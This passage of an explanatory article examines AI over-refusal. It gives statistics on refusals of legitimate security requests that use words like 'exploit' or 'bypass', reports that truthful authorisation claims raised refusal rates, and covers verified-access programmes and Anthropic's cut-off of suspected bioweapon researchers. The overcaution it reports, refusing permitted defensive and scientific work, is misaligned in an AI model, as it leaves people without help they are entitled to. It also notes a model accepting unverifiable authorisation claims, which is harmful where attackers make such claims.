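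Vocabulary probably caused some of the misreading. Requests containing words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the user said they were defending a system or taking part in an exercise. But these requests may also have asked for riskier help than requests about logs, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the words. A better test would replace "payload" with a neutral term and leave the rest of the request unchanged.

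The researchers did test statements about authorisation, such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), in the same controlled way. When they removed these statements from requests that models had refused, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The starting rate was presumably below 100% because models answered many of the requests when they received them again. Similarly, in legal settings, a sign that the user had official business made small models more likely to refuse.

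Campbell thinks models treat a claim of authorisation as confirmation that the task is dangerous. As with the legal prompts, the models may also have learned to distrust such claims. That could be sensible in ordinary traffic, but it was a mistake in this competition, where everyone was telling the truth. The conversations contain no requests from attackers, so they can't show whether the models were generally too cautious or unable to tell defenders from attackers.

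### Verified access

Campbell recommends that systems establish authorisation outside the conversation instead of relying on a claim in the prompt. Anyone can type such a claim, and in Anthropic's tests Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. Under a verified-access programme, the company checks who the customer is and then relaxes the classifiers for that customer.

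Anthropic runs two programmes that give approved professionals models with more permissive safeguards: the Life Sciences Verification Program for biology and the Cyber Verification Program for security work. OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with beneficial aims.

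In these programmes, the same request gets different labels depending on who sends it, and this need not involve any change in values. Suppose that one in 1,000 members of the public who ask a certain virology question means harm (0.1%), compared with one in 100,000 verified researchers (0.001%). A company that considers missing a harmful request 10,000 times as bad as flagging a benign one, whoever sends the request, should flag requests above a risk of about 0.01%. It would then flag the public's requests and answer the researchers'.

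Some people with a good reason to ask cannot get verified. OpenAI's programme is for institutions with a service agreement, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls before granting access. A large drug company can meet these conditions more easily than a small laboratory, a student or an independent security researcher. Any remaining false positives will therefore mostly affect people without institutional support.

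Research also suffers while scientists wait for a programme to open. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it expected some biomedical researchers to gain access within weeks. In August, Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* still described life science research as blocked in the company's most capable model, and when Anthropic announced Fable 5.1 in September, it said scientists would be able to enrol "soon". Anthropic's own scientists had already used Mythos 5 to design proteins, and reported that it made parts of the work about ten times faster. For several months, researchers outside Anthropic and its selected partners had to do such work with less capable models.

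Verification also establishes who people are more reliably than what they intend. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had cut off scientists whose use of Claude "could support biological weapons development", as quoted in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026). *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes one of the five cases. In May, a classifier flagged a request to draft a grant application for altering the chikungunya virus so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. The user had links to a military research institute.

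According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, Anthropic couldn't determine whether the researchers' aims were benign or malicious. It closed the accounts because the users were doing sensitive research while trying to hide their location and the purpose of the work. The users apparently had real scientific careers, so a programme that checked only credentials might have approved some of them.

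Another case involved the automated design of toxic venom peptides, which are small protein fragments. A month earlier, Anthropic had used the history of captopril, a blood pressure drug that came from research on snake venom, to illustrate how hard it is to tell beneficial biology from harmful biology. A request about venom could be either, so the judgment has to depend heavily on the user's identity and conduct.

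Companies can use what they know about a person to restrict access as well as to extend it. Leong reports that Anthropic banned some accounts and limited suspicious ones to older models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. If some of those users were working on vaccines, restricting them was a mistake, but Anthropic can't count such mistakes because it doesn't know the users' intentions.
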